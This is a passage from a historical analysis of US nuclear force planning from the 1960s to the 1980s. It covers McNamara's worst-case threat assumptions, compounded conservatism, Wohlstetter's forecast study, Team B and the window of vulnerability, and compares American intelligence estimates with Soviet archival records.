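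This extreme case differed in kind from the top of an intelligence estimate because it assumed fewer missiles but many more warheads. It gave the Soviet Union 650 ICBM launchers, while the agencies thought 800 possible by 1970. But 200 of the 650 were SS-9s with as many as 15 warheads each. With one warhead on each of the others, the force would have had up to 3,450 warheads, more than four times as many as 800 single-warhead missiles would have carried.

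McNamara used the same method a year later with different numbers. His 1966 memorandum to Johnson made the Soviet MIRVs fewer, later and less accurate, and the missile defence thicker:

| | Extreme case, November 1965 | Worst case, 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| First SS-9s with MIRVs | 25 by mid-1969 | 50 in fiscal 1971 |
| Largest number of SS-9s with MIRVs | 200 | 150 |
| Warheads on each | up to 15 | 6 |
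| Warheads on all of them | up to 3,000 | 900 |
| Radius within which half would land | 1,200 feet | 2,000 feet, later 1,500 |
| Long-range interceptors, 1972 | 2,400 | 2,475 |
| Short-range interceptors around targets, 1972 | none | 1,800 |

The agencies had no evidence of Soviet MIRVs in either year. In 1965 McNamara added that they had seen little Soviet work on penetration aids, the decoys and other devices that help a warhead get past a defence, and that engineers would logically have developed these before MIRVs. For the 1965 case, planners gave the Soviet Union the same starting date for MIRVs that they projected for the United States, and modelled its interceptors on one the Pentagon was developing. An American advance could therefore increase the greater-than-expected threat the following year, even if Soviet engineers had done nothing.

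### What would have survived

The published copies of the memoranda leave out most figures for surviving American weapons. Kitchen (1966), in *Force Structure*, a State Department analysis written for the Secretary of State, preserves some of them. If the Soviet Union attacked in 1972 with the force the Pentagon thought most likely, about 2,340 weapons carried by missiles and 830 carried by bombers would survive. Together they could deliver 2,280 megatons on the Soviet Union. By Enthoven and Smith's figures 200 one-megaton warheads would be enough for the standard, so the surviving force had roughly ten times the explosive power it needed. (The comparison is rough, because several small warheads do more damage to cities than one large warhead of the same total power.)

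The surplus was so large that the expected threat could hardly justify a better force. Jeffrey Kitchen, the State Department official who signed the analysis, explained that the planners had designed the 1972 force against three higher threats: a very extensive Soviet missile defence, 150 SS-9s with accurate MIRVs, and both together. He reported that American missiles and bombers could still kill 35 per cent of the Soviet population against both together. That is well above the standard of 20 to 25 per cent, but it includes the effect of the improvements McNamara was proposing.

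Bombers account for part of the margin. In the 1966 memorandum McNamara judged the missile force mostly on its own, then noted that missiles and bombers together were clearly adequate "even against the most extreme threat". In 1965 he had written that the newer B-52s could carry out assured destruction against existing Soviet air defences even if every missile failed. Each part of the force insured against the failure of another, and the larger threat mattered most to planners who wanted the missiles alone to be enough.

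### How the larger threat picked the weapons

In 1965 McNamara had to choose between two ways of strengthening the missile force. The Air Force wanted the Improved Capability Missile, a land-based weapon with five times the payload of the Minuteman II. The Navy's candidate was Poseidon, a larger submarine missile that would fit into existing Polaris boats. The Department of Defense memorandum compares them by what it would cost, over ten years, to have a thousand pounds of payload left after a Soviet attack. A low attack destroys 10 per cent of the land-based missiles and a high attack, taken from the extreme case, destroys 90 per cent. The costs below are in millions of dollars:

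| Missile | After the low attack | After the high attack |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II | 4.9 | 44.0 |
| Improved Capability Missile | 4.2 | 38.0 |
| Polaris A-3 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| Poseidon | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The Air Force's missile was three times as cost-effective as Poseidon against the expected threat but only a third as cost-effective against the extreme one. A thousand pounds of reliable payload on the Air Force's missile cost $3.8 million before any attack, so if a share s of the missiles survived, each surviving thousand pounds cost $3.8 million divided by s. Poseidon's cost stayed at $12.5 million because the planners assumed that the Soviet Union could not find submarines at sea. The two costs were equal when s was about 0.3, so Poseidon was the better choice only if a Soviet attack would destroy more than about 70 per cent of the land-based missiles. That could happen only if Moscow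 acquired accurate MIRVs or far more missiles than anyone forecast. The comparison favoured Poseidon by leaving out the cost of the submarines, which the Navy had already paid for.

McNamara turned down development of the Air Force's missile, which would have cost about $1.3 billion. He recommended full-scale development of Poseidon, which would cost about $1.1 billion and have its first missiles available in 1970. He also considered 1969 and 1971, but thought 1970 left an ample margin against a threat he called extremely high and very unlikely.

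Poseidon also addressed the missile defence problem. Kitchen reported that it could carry up to 14 small warheads. Under the later plan to convert 31 submarines, each with 16 missiles, about 280 missiles would be at sea if the same 56 per cent were on station. Fully loaded, they could send some 3,900 warheads against a defence able to engage 3,000 targets.

Penetration aids met the same danger more cheaply. In 1965 McNamara estimated that clouds of chaff, which hide a warhead from radar, would cost the United States less than a tenth of what a missile defence would cost the Soviet Union. He recommended developing new aids for the Minuteman and Polaris missiles and asked for $30 million to produce some of them, to be held in reserve until he decided whether to go ahead.

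Minuteman III, by contrast, could be justified by the expected threat alone. In 1965 McNamara listed improvements to the Minuteman force among the issues that arose from that threat. The new missile carried three MIRVs, which could destroy three separate unprotected targets, and it would be more accurate than the missiles it replaced. The greater-than-expected threat strengthened the case, since the extra warheads would also help to get through a missile defence.

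### Cheap options and long lead times

McNamara had explained his approach to uncertainty in the memorandum for fiscal 1966 to 1970. He distinguished technical uncertainty about whether a weapon could be built to perform as required, operational uncertainty about whether it would work in a war, and strategic uncertainty about what forces the enemy would build and how he would use them. Research and testing could reduce the first two. For the third, the memorandum recommends buying "insurance" by keeping options open, such as developing a new bomber or a missile defence without yet deploying it. McNamara wrote that how much insurance to buy was among the hardest decisions he faced, and that no mechanical rule could replace judgment.

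Enthoven and Smith's office helped make the case for testing against the larger threat, which rested on lead times. In 1965 American officials expected three to four years' warning of a new Soviet system of this kind, and possibly less for MIRVs, while Poseidon would take about five years from the start of development to service. If the Pentagon waited until it saw Soviet MIRVs, it could therefore be too late. Starting development early made up the difference, and development was usually the cheap part of a program.

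McNamara also used lead times to justify waiting. He put off the decision to produce penetration aids because he thought that the United States, once it had developed them, could produce and install them faster than the Soviet Union could build an extensive missile defence. He postponed a larger fallout-shelter programme because shelters took less time to build than the other parts of a national defence.

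The memoranda of 1965 and 1966 show how much less it could cost to keep an option than to use it:

| Possible weapon | Cost of the next step | Cost of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Nike-X missile defence (1965) | about $400 million in fiscal 1967 | $15.7 billion investment, as the Army proposed |
| New heavy bomber (1965) | $11 million more in fiscal 1967 | at least $8.9 billion for 200 aircraft |
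| Missile defence of Minuteman silos (1966) | $240 million over two years | $5.3 billion over five years |
| Missile ships disguised as merchant vessels (1966) | $86 million | $2.6 billion for 20 ships |

In 1966 McNamara declined to commit to the silo defence, the missile ships, ten additional Poseidon submarines or an advanced ICBM, which he was keeping under study. All four were hedges against a Soviet force more extreme than the one he was already planning for.

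An option was useful only if the Secretary could leave it unused, but McNamara chose to exercise the option on Poseidon. In November 1965 he said that he did not yet have to decide whether to produce the missile. In the next year's memorandum he recommended deploying it on 31 submarines, at a cost of $3.2 billion over five years, although his own analysis now projected a milder Soviet MIRV threat that would arrive two years later than previously expected.

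There was some evidence for the growth in the missile defence part of the threat. The Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow, which American officials expected to have 16 to 32 launchers in 1967 or 1968, and a second system near Leningrad and across the European part of the country, which might have been meant for missiles, bombers or both. According to Kitchen, the CIA and the State Department thought the second system was probably for defence against bombers, but McNamara told the President that Soviet priorities suggested missile defence. Even on his reading, the 2,475 long-range interceptors in the 1966 threat were almost eighty times the highest number of launchers expected at Moscow.

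McNamara also argued that Poseidon was much more effective for the money than Polaris, an argument that applied whatever the Soviet Union did. By then the government had also committed itself to the $1.1 billion development, the more expensive part of the programme. Once that was complete, equipping 22 submarines with Poseidon would cost about $700 million. Developing the missile as a hedge had thus made deployment look cheap, which made it easier to go ahead on weaker evidence. The memoranda do not show how much each of these considerations counted.

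### Pessimism multiplied

The greater-than-expected threat combined many unfavourable assumptions. In the 1965 analysis, planners used values that were "pessimistic for the U.S." throughout for the reliability, power and accuracy of Soviet weapons, and assumed that the United States had no missile defence. In the extreme case, they assumed that the Soviet Union would have the maximum feasible MIRV force at a very early date. They also assumed that American forces would attack Soviet cities in order of size, against a defence designed for that attack. McNamara conceded that concentrating on some of the cities would have given much better results.

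Pessimistic values for several factors in one calculation compound because the factors multiply, an effect called compounded conservatism. In an example with invented numbers, a planner needs 200 warheads to arrive, each on its own missile. Each missile must survive the attack, work properly and get through the defence.

| Assumptions | Chance of surviving | Chance of working | Chance of penetrating | Missiles needed |
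|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 347 |
| Pessimistic | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 952 |

On the expected values, each missile has a 57.6 per cent chance of delivering its warhead (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9), so delivering 200 warheads requires about 347 missiles (200 ÷ 0.576). On the pessimistic values, the chance falls to 21 per cent and the requirement rises to about 952 missiles, nearly three times as many, although none of the three changes looks outrageous on its own.

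If each pessimistic value has a one-in-ten chance of being right, and the three are independent, the chance that all three are right is one in a thousand. The planner would have bought 952 missiles to meet that case, while believing that he had made ordinary one-in-ten allowances.

The planner can do better by asking how likely each size of force is to be enough. If each factor takes either its expected or its pessimistic value, the single pessimistic value that raises the requirement most is low survival, which brings it to 556 missiles. A force of 556 is therefore enough if no more than one factor takes its pessimistic value, and the chance of that is about 97 per cent. The remaining 396 missiles cover the other 3 per cent. A government that knew this might still want them, given the consequences if deterrence failed.

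The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If a single cause made the three pessimistic values always occur together, their joint chance would be one in ten and the larger force would look much more sensible. A large Soviet research effort might well produce both accurate warheads and good interceptors. Limited money made the combination less likely, since a rouble spent on interceptors could not buy MIRVs. No one in Washington in 1965 could measure how these effects balanced, so no one could say how unlikely the combined threat was. McNamara called it "very unlikely" and gave no number.

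In the Department of Defense memorandum of 1965, his staff calculated the cost of compensating for missiles that performed worse than expected. They started with a force that would be barely adequate if it performed as expected. If missiles are worth only a fraction e of their planned value, the force must be 1/e times as large, which means 25 per cent more missiles when e is 0.8, 67 per cent more at 0.6, 150 per cent more at 0.4 and 400 per cent more at 0.2. The calculated costs, evidently in billions of dollars, are 0.8, 2.0, 4.5 and 12.0. They rise almost exactly in proportion to the number of added missiles, so each further drop of 0.2 in e costs more than the one before.

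McNamara used these figures to argue against spending more on bombers as insurance. B-52s became cheaper than extra missiles only if the missiles fell below about half their expected effectiveness, or about 30 per cent if Soviet air defences improved. He treated such low effectiveness as implausible. Yet the pessimistic values in the example above, each of which looks moderate, multiply to 36 per cent of the expected product, so a planner can overlook an extreme assumption when it is spread over three numbers.

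The planners were also less pessimistic about American communications than about Soviet warheads. As their fears for Minuteman grew, they relied more on submarines, but the government had no dependable way to order submarines to fire after an attack. McNamara reported in the same memorandum that the main system in the Atlantic relied on two very-low-frequency transmitters, that these and the command post at Norfolk, Virginia, were extremely vulnerable, and that neither of the stopgaps under consideration would be good enough. He gave the problem a very high priority for study. But the calculations of surviving payload counted every surviving submarine missile as one that could be fired.

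### Where the larger threat stops

In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, McNamara said that security depends on assuming "a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. Only the word "plausible" limits that assumption. The intelligence estimates had an upper limit, even if the agencies argued about it, because analysts had to defend it as something the Soviet Union might really do. A threat defined as greater than expected has no such limit, since a planner can always assume another hundred SS-9s or better accuracy.

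McNamara did try to limit the threats he planned against. In the 1966 memorandum he wrote that more extreme threats were possible but too unlikely to justify further action, given Soviet technology and the expense. The combined threat he was already planning against would cost Moscow about $30 billion over five years, $25 billion of it for missile defence, and raise its spending on strategic forces by about 40 per cent. It would also leave the Soviet Union with a poor deterrent. On the very conservative assumptions a Soviet planner might make, the older missiles, submarine missiles and SS-9s that survived an American first strike would kill less than 10 per cent of Americans. To restore its deterrent within the same budget, Moscow would have to spend less on MIRVs or interceptors.

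The cost argument had force because it rested on what a Soviet government would have to give up. But affordability had been a weak check before, since the 1957 estimate of 500 Soviet ICBMs had passed it. McNamara also never explained why a 40 per cent increase was plausible and a larger one was not.

Kitchen, at the State Department, also wrote that the memorandum did not make clear what developments would require the United States to use the further hedges. A hedge held as an option needs a trigger, such as the first Soviet flight test of a MIRV. Without one, a Secretary could exercise the option whenever the services and Congress pressed hard enough. The planners could likewise enlarge or shrink the threat they planned against from one year to the next. The changes between the 1965 and 1966 versions may have been improvements, but no intelligence estimate required them.

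By the early 1970s critics were using this practice to help explain the arms race in general. They charged, in Wohlstetter's (1974) summary, that Washington overestimated future Soviet forces, compounded the error by designing its own against a threat "greater even than the one we expect", and then committed itself to spending it did not need. Wohlstetter rejected the charge, replying that American projections of Soviet offensive forces had run too low after the missile gap. If he was right, planners had some reason to allow for more than the estimate. But the greater-than-expected threats of 1965 and 1966 differed from the estimates mostly in the quality of Soviet weapons, so an underestimate of missile numbers does not by itself justify them.

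Assured destruction worked well as a ceiling on the number of missiles. It gave the force a definite task, which McNamara could cite against requests for more, and the force stayed at 1,000 Minuteman and 656 submarine missiles. In 1966 he again refused the Joint Chiefs' recommendation to deploy Nike-X, although his staff now estimated that the Soviet Union would have to spend about as much to overcome an American defence as the United States spent to build it. Earlier studies had put the American cost at two to ten times the Soviet one.

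The ceiling did much less to limit warheads. By Kitchen's count, the American missile force carried about 1,400 warheads in 1966. Under the previous year's programme it would have carried 2,130 by the early 1970s, and under the new one it would carry 4,060, with about the same total explosive power. The number of launchers would not increase, so McNamara could truthfully tell Congress that he was not adding missiles. In the 1966 memorandum he told the President that Soviet leaders seemed to see American forces as a possible first-strike threat, and the new warheads would be more accurate as well as more numerous.

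## Underestimates, Team B and later disputes over Soviet strength, 1964–1991

While Robert McNamara was assessing American forces against Soviet MIRVs and missile defences that did not yet exist, the Soviet Union was building far more missile silos than he had forecast. American analysts underestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs for most of the 1960s, contrary to the common belief that military intelligence always exaggerates. From the mid-1970s their estimates were too high again, but this time they overestimated the quality of Soviet missiles and how quickly new ones would appear.

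### The build-up that analysts missed

In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the former CIA estimator Raymond Garthoff describes a bias towards the most plausible worst case in American estimates of the Soviet threat. Analysts thought this prudent, he writes, because an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only lead to more forces than necessary. They nevertheless underestimated the Soviet missile force in the mid-1960s. The number of Soviet ICBM launchers had levelled off at 209 between 1963 and 1965, and in April 1965 McNamara said there was no indication that Moscow wanted a strategic nuclear force "as large as ours". The number of launchers rose to 340 by October 1966 and 720 a year later.

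The table compares three American forecasts with the later counts. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) takes the counts for 1970 and 1971 from Soviet archives. These counts leave out the oldest missiles, so the full totals were higher.

| Forecast made | For | Soviet ICBM launchers forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1962 | mid-1967 | 350 to 650 | about 570 |
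| 1965 | mid-1970 | 500 to 800 | at least 1,254 |
| 1966 | 1971 | 660 to 1,000 | at least 1,308 |

Kitchen reported in 1966 that Soviet crews were installing the SS-11, a small new ICBM, about 20 per cent faster than the highest previous estimate. The Pentagon raised its forecast range for 1971 accordingly, but the top of the new range was still about 300 launchers too low.

Air Force intelligence had said in June 1961 that the Soviet Union might have 1,450 ICBMs by mid-1966. The Soviet Union reached that number in 1971. The Air Force had roughly foreseen the size of the eventual force, but missiles ordered to match it in 1966 would have been about five years early.

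The CIA reviewed its own forecasts in February 1976 and April 1989, and Garthoff included both reviews in the documents accompanying his chapter. According to the 1989 review, by the time satellite photographs had brought the ICBM estimates down, the Soviet Union had deployed most of its medium-range missiles opposite Europe and solved the technical problems of its early ICBMs. It was therefore ready for a large build-up just as American forecasts reached their lowest.

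The 1976 review attributes the underestimates to the estimators' view of Soviet aims. The reviewers concluded that the estimators had given too much weight to the difficulty of catching up with the United States and staying level, and too little to the political, institutional and military pressures in Moscow to keep building. They thought this was partly because the estimators themselves doubted that going much beyond equality would have any real military value. In 1960 analysts had assumed that Moscow would build its first ICBM in large numbers, as Washington would have done, and a few years later they assumed it would settle for what an American planner might consider enough.

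### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Albert Wohlstetter used these errors to attack the claim that Washington invariably overestimated Soviet forces. He searched the Posture Statements, the Secretary of Defense's annual reports on the defence programme, for long-term forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers. He found 51, made between 1962 and 1971, and compared them with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the dates they covered, the last of which was mid-1972.

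| | ICBMs | Submarine missiles | Heavy bombers | Medium bombers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 51 |
| Low end above the outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle above the outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| High end above the outcome | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Middle as a share of the outcome, on average | 67% | 74% | 91% | 77% | |

These percentages overstate the forecasts' accuracy, because each forecast included missiles that the Soviet Union had already built or started. In a hypothetical case, the Soviet Union has 700 launchers finished or under construction, the forecast for four years ahead is 1,000, and the actual total is 1,500. The forecast is 67 per cent of the actual total, but it included only 300 of the 800 new launchers, or 38 per cent. When Wohlstetter made this kind of adjustment, the middle forecast of new ICBMs averaged a third of the actual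 number, and for submarine missiles a little under half.

Forecasts of launchers already under construction were very accurate, averaging 3 per cent too low for ICBMs and 2 per cent too high for submarine missiles. An ICBM silo took about a year and a half to build, so analysts could tell from satellites what the force would be that far ahead. Beyond that they had to guess what Moscow would order next, and nearly all the error came from those guesses.

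Wohlstetter chose the Posture Statements over the intelligence estimates because they gave the precise numbers that the Secretary used to support his programmes. He also relied on the Secretary's assurance that the top of his range was higher than the highest national estimate. The Pentagon's internal figures did not always exceed the national estimates. In 1966 Kitchen noted that the latest National Intelligence Estimate gave slightly higher ICBM numbers than McNamara's memorandum to the President.

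### What the count left out

A critic in The New York Review of Books replied that the previous twenty years showed quite the reverse of what Wohlstetter claimed. Which of them is right depends partly on which forecasts one counts. Wohlstetter's series begins in 1962, just after the largest overestimates, and treats the missile gap as a brief exception. The 51 forecasts are also not independent. Eleven concern the same ICBM build-up, so a single mistaken belief about Soviet plans, repeated each year, would produce most of the errors among those eleven.

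Wohlstetter answered the first objection in advance by pointing out that the missile gap was only a gap in ICBMs. Over the same years the agencies had greatly underestimated the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe, and by 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out. Garthoff reports that in 1960 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to stop at about 250 medium- and intermediate-range launchers, but it built 709. They had also expected its medium bombers to level off at about 700, but by 1960 it had more than twice that number. Garthoff attributes both mistakes to Americans judging Soviet needs by their own concern with intercontinental weapons. Still, a missile that could reach only Europe did not threaten the bomber bases in the United States, so American planners used the ICBM figure to size their forces.

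The more damaging objection is that Wohlstetter counted launchers and aircraft, while American planners worried mainly about what those launchers might carry. The CIA's 1976 review found that the previous decade's estimates had been too low for the number of Soviet warheads and the weight Soviet missiles could carry, but had expected high accuracy too soon. They had also overestimated Soviet willingness to build missile defences beyond Moscow. McNamara had justified Poseidon, a submarine missile with many warheads, largely by the threat of such defences. The United States therefore bought its new warheads to counter a threat the agencies had overestimated. It kept the same number of launchers while the Soviet force grew past the forecasts.

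Other critics argued about how to measure nuclear superiority at all. Paul C. Warnke, a former Defense Department official, argued instead that competing for nuclear advantage was senseless, and disputed neither Wohlstetter's scholarship nor his conclusions, according to *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, by Warnke's grandson (Warnke, 2019). Wohlstetter's numbers therefore held up fairly well. They refute the claim that American officials always overestimated Soviet forces, but they do not show that officials underestimated the threats that led them to buy weapons.

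### Whether the missile gap made analysts too cautious

Wohlstetter thought that the public embarrassment of the missile gap had encouraged a swing to the opposite extreme, underestimating Soviet strength. He saw the gap itself as a similar swing, since officials had just discovered in 1957 that the first Soviet ICBM test came earlier than they had expected.

The timing fits the explanation that embarrassment over the missile gap led the agencies to guess too low, but this does not account for all the errors. In 1960, before that embarrassment, they underestimated Soviet medium-range missiles while still overestimating ICBMs. They also underestimated medium bombers throughout the 1960s because they kept expecting the Soviet Union to retire them. Neither the 1976 review nor the summary of the 1989 one lists fear of another missile gap among the causes.

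There was also a real pause in Soviet ICBM construction between 1963 and 1965, and a cautious analyst with no memory of the missile gap might well have expected it to continue. That makes the low forecasts of 1964 and 1965 easy to excuse, but it is harder to explain those made after the Soviet Union had doubled its force in a single year. In his January 1968 Posture Statement, the Secretary still predicted that construction would slow down, and Wohlstetter found no sign that forecasters had learned from the earlier errors. His second explanation, that many Americans believed a few hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack and assumed Soviet leaders agreed, fits these later forecasts better.

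According to *The Great Society and the Politics of Assured Destruction, 1963–1966*, President Johnson and McNamara had relied on Moscow accepting a smaller force, which let them hold down military spending while they paid for social programmes. The unexpected Soviet build-up upset that arrangement and led them to seek talks on limiting strategic weapons. The resulting 1972 SALT (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) agreement set ceilings on launchers. The intelligence agencies' forecasts of launcher numbers were accurate for the rest of the decade.

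### Team B

By the mid-1970s the argument had moved to MIRVs, which the agreement did not limit. The Soviet Union deployed its first ICBM with MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year. The RAND analyst Lambeth wrote in *The Evolving Soviet Strategic Threat* (1975) that Moscow appeared to be close to being able to disarm the Minuteman force.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, pressed for a second opinion on the agencies' estimates. George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, agreed in 1976. Three panels of outside experts examined the same secret evidence as the regular analysts, who became known as Team A. One panel studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another studied Soviet air defence against low-flying bombers, and a third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic aims.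 The two sides argued over their drafts in the autumn, before the agencies finished that year's estimate. "Team B" usually means the Pipes panel. Its members had been chosen for their more pessimistic views of the Soviet Union, so its work was a test of one alternative view rather than a neutral check.

The Team B panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and the ability to win a nuclear war. Air Force intelligence had been saying much the same in footnotes to the estimates since 1960, and after Team B the idea moved into the main text. An estimate issued in early 1978 said that the Soviet goal was to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". But analysts were already moving in that direction before Team B. The CIA's review of February 1976, months before the panels met, had concluded that the estimates of the 1960s failed to convey Moscow's determination to build a large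 force able to fight a war.

Team B expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfires, a new medium bomber, by early 1984, but it had about 235 that year. The agencies also disagreed about whether the Backfire was meant to attack the United States. Air Force intelligence stressed that it had some intercontinental range. The CIA thought it was best suited to attacking targets in Europe and Asia, and Garthoff confirms that the Soviet Union eventually deployed it for those missions.

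Before Team B, the agencies estimated that the first Soviet missiles with MIRVs had a circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half the warheads land, of about 470 metres. Afterwards they generally assumed about 400 metres. According to Soviet records, the CEP was 650 to 700 metres, so the agencies had already overestimated the missiles' accuracy, and Team B's influence increased the error.

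Team B found no evidence that Moscow had deployed a way of tracking American submarines without listening for their noise, but suggested that one might already exist undetected. The panel treated the lack of evidence as a reason for concern, although a fruitless search should have made such a system seem somewhat less likely, as with the missing launch sites of 1960. The CIA's 1976 review had found that Soviet ability to threaten American missile submarines remained very low despite vigorous efforts, as the estimates had predicted.

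### The window of vulnerability as a calculation

These estimates led to the idea of a "window of vulnerability", a period in the early and middle 1980s when Soviet missiles would supposedly be able to destroy most American ICBMs in their silos. The window would close when new American missiles arrived. In the late 1970s analysts often said that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of the American ICBM force with as few as 210 of its own 1,400 ICBMs.

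The figure of 210 comes from assigning two warheads to each of the 1,054 US ICBMs. That takes 2,108 warheads, and the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, could carry ten, so about 210 missiles were enough. By Podvig's figures, the Soviet Union had 226 of the improved ten-warhead SS-18s in 1982, so it did acquire enough warheads.

The 90 per cent figure depended on accuracy. Assume that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within a distance R and otherwise leaves it intact. On the usual assumption about how misses scatter, one warhead has a chance p = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²) of landing within R, and two independent warheads have a chance 1 − (1 − p)² of destroying the silo. Because the CEP is squared, a small improvement in accuracy can greatly change both chances.

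The next table uses R = 260 metres for every missile. Real warheads differed in power, but this simplification roughly reproduces the agencies' 1981 judgment that two warheads per silo would destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman force.

| CEP | Source of the figure | Silos destroyed, one warhead each | Silos destroyed, two warheads each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 m | Soviet records, first SS-17 and SS-18 with MIRVs | 9% | 17% |
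| 470 m | US estimate for those missiles before Team B | 19% | 35% |
| 400 m | US estimate for those missiles after Team B | 25% | 44% |
| 350–400 m | Soviet planners' figure for the improved missiles of 1979 | 25–32% | 44–53% |
| 220–280 m | US estimate for the improved missiles | 45–62% | 70–86% |

At a CEP of 375 metres, the same formula gives seven warheads per silo to destroy 90 per cent of the force. Attacking 1,000 Minuteman silos would then take about 7,000 warheads, more than the Soviet Union had on all its ICBMs at any time in the early 1980s. Overestimating Soviet accuracy by about 125 metres was therefore enough to make an attack look feasible when it would have used up the whole land-based force.

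Even if the 90 per cent figure had been right, the United States would have kept its submarines, many of its bombers and some of its ICBMs. An American estimate of 1980 judged that the other forces alone could destroy more than 70 per cent of Soviet economic value. Those who feared the window replied that a President left without accurate ICBMs could retaliate only against cities, and would hesitate because Moscow would still have enough missiles to destroy American cities. Their argument did not depend on a Soviet attack being likely, because they believed that Moscow could use the advantage to pressure Washington in a crisis. But a Soviet leader would have had to be confident that the calculation was right and that the President would not retaliate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* observed at the time that the thesis was exclusively Western and that nobody could cite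 a Soviet authority for it.

### What Soviet records showed

Podvig drew much of his evidence from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The papers include results of missile flight tests, which showed a CEP of about 400 metres for the improved SS-17 and similar accuracy for the improved SS-18 and SS-19. The test range was about 6,300 kilometres long, but missiles fired at the United States would have had to travel 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres, and errors normally grow with distance.

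In the mid-1970s, American analysts expected the missiles that the Soviet Union would deploy in the early 1980s to have a CEP of about 280 metres. When the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its existing missiles in October 1977, the analysts apparently mistook these for the new generation and credited them with even better accuracy. But Soviet engineers had mainly changed the guidance system and the stage that releases the warheads. The Soviet Union did not decide to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 metres until 1983, or deploy them until 1988. Podvig calculates that the Soviet ability to destroy Minuteman silos barely reached in 1991 the level that American intelligence had estimated ten years earlier.

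The agencies also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos. They assumed that the silos could withstand blast pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch, and sometimes 15,000 or more. In 1979 the strongest silos were built for 1,500, and about 40 per cent of all silos for 150 or less. Podvig estimates that about 300 Soviet ICBMs would have survived an American first strike that year, roughly 40 per cent fewer than American intelligence believed. The errors on accuracy and silo strength both made Soviet forces look stronger. A 1978 estimate projected that if each side attacked the other in 1988 with two warheads per silo, about 670 Soviet missiles would survive but at most about 17 American ones.

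The records are weaker evidence about Soviet aims than about Soviet missile accuracy. Podvig finds that after a bitter internal debate around 1970, Moscow chose missiles in stronger silos so that it could retaliate after an attack. It then developed mobile missiles and radiation-resistant electronics, and dropped a guided warhead that would have greatly improved accuracy. A government preparing to fight a nuclear war might also want missiles that survive, so the investment in protection does not by itself establish Soviet aims. Dropping the guided warhead is better evidence, because a government that wanted to destroy American silos would have had strong reason to keep it.

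Former Soviet officers also told interviewers in the early 1990s that they had not sought a first-strike force, though they had an interest in saying so. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that the Soviet high command saw from satellite photographs that American silos were poorly protected and close together, a vulnerability that also frightened Americans, and decided that the missiles in them must be meant for a first strike.

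The main American response to the window of vulnerability was the MX, a large ICBM with ten warheads accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos. The Air Force wanted to base it so that it would survive a Soviet attack. But in 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible, and recommended putting the MX into existing Minuteman silos, whose supposed vulnerability had helped to justify the new missile. The Air Force eventually deployed 50 there. In 1985 the intelligence agencies raised their estimate of the SS-19's CEP from about 220 to about 390 metres, close to the Soviet figure.

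### How fast the Soviet Union would modernise

The agencies also expected the Soviet Union to replace its weapons faster than it did. In 1975 they predicted that it would replace more than 90 per cent of its missile launchers and bombers within ten years, but it replaced less than 60 per cent. The CIA's 1989 review found the same error in every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986. Analysts had offered high, moderate and low projections since 1970 to show how Soviet plans might vary, but even the low ones assumed too much modernisation.

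The review traces part of this to the build-up of the late 1960s. Analysts missed it when it began, then used it as a guide to how fast Moscow would deploy later missiles, but the Soviet Union never matched that pace again. They also expected 10 of 17 new weapons too early and only one too late, because they misunderstood what the Soviet military wanted and because arms control limits and technical failures delayed some programmes.

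In the mid-1970s the agencies forecast total Soviet warheads accurately, partly because their errors cancelled out. They assumed too much modernisation but only about half the real number of warheads on each submarine missile. Their forecasts of ICBM warheads for the 1980s were less accurate. In 1981 and 1982 they predicted about 10,000 by 1988 if Moscow ignored the SALT II limits. Multiplying the missiles in Podvig's table by the warheads they carried gives about 6,500, the top of the 6,200 to 6,500 range that Soviet planners had set as their target years before.

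The table below lists the main American overestimates and underestimates of Soviet strength. Among these, the largest underestimates had little effect on American long-range forces, while most of the overestimates helped to justify new forces. The list is not a representative sample of American estimates, because historians have paid most attention to the ones that led to weapons.

| What analysts estimated | Estimate | Outcome | Error | American forces it helped to justify |
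|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers, 1955–57 | 700 to 800 | No more than 150, plus 50 tankers | Too high | More B-52s |
| ICBM launchers, 1960, for mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 4 | Too high | Early increases in Minuteman and Polaris |
| Medium- and intermediate-range launchers, 1960 | 250 | 709 | Too low | No long-range forces |
| ICBM launchers, 1965, for mid-1970 | 500 to 800 | At least 1,254 | Too low | None; Minuteman stayed at 1,000 |
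| Missile defences, mid-1960s | Systems beyond Moscow | Moscow only | Too high | Poseidon and MIRVs |
| Share of long-range forces replaced, 1975–85 | Over 90% | Under 60% | Too high | Part of the case for the build-up of the 1980s |
| CEP of the improved ICBMs, late 1970s | 220 to 280 m | 350 to 400 m | Accuracy too high | MX and Trident II, an accurate submarine missile |
| ICBM warheads, 1981–82, for 1988 | About 10,000 | About 6,500 | Too high | Part of the case for the build-up of the 1980s |

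## Whether planning for the worst case is prudent or provokes the threat

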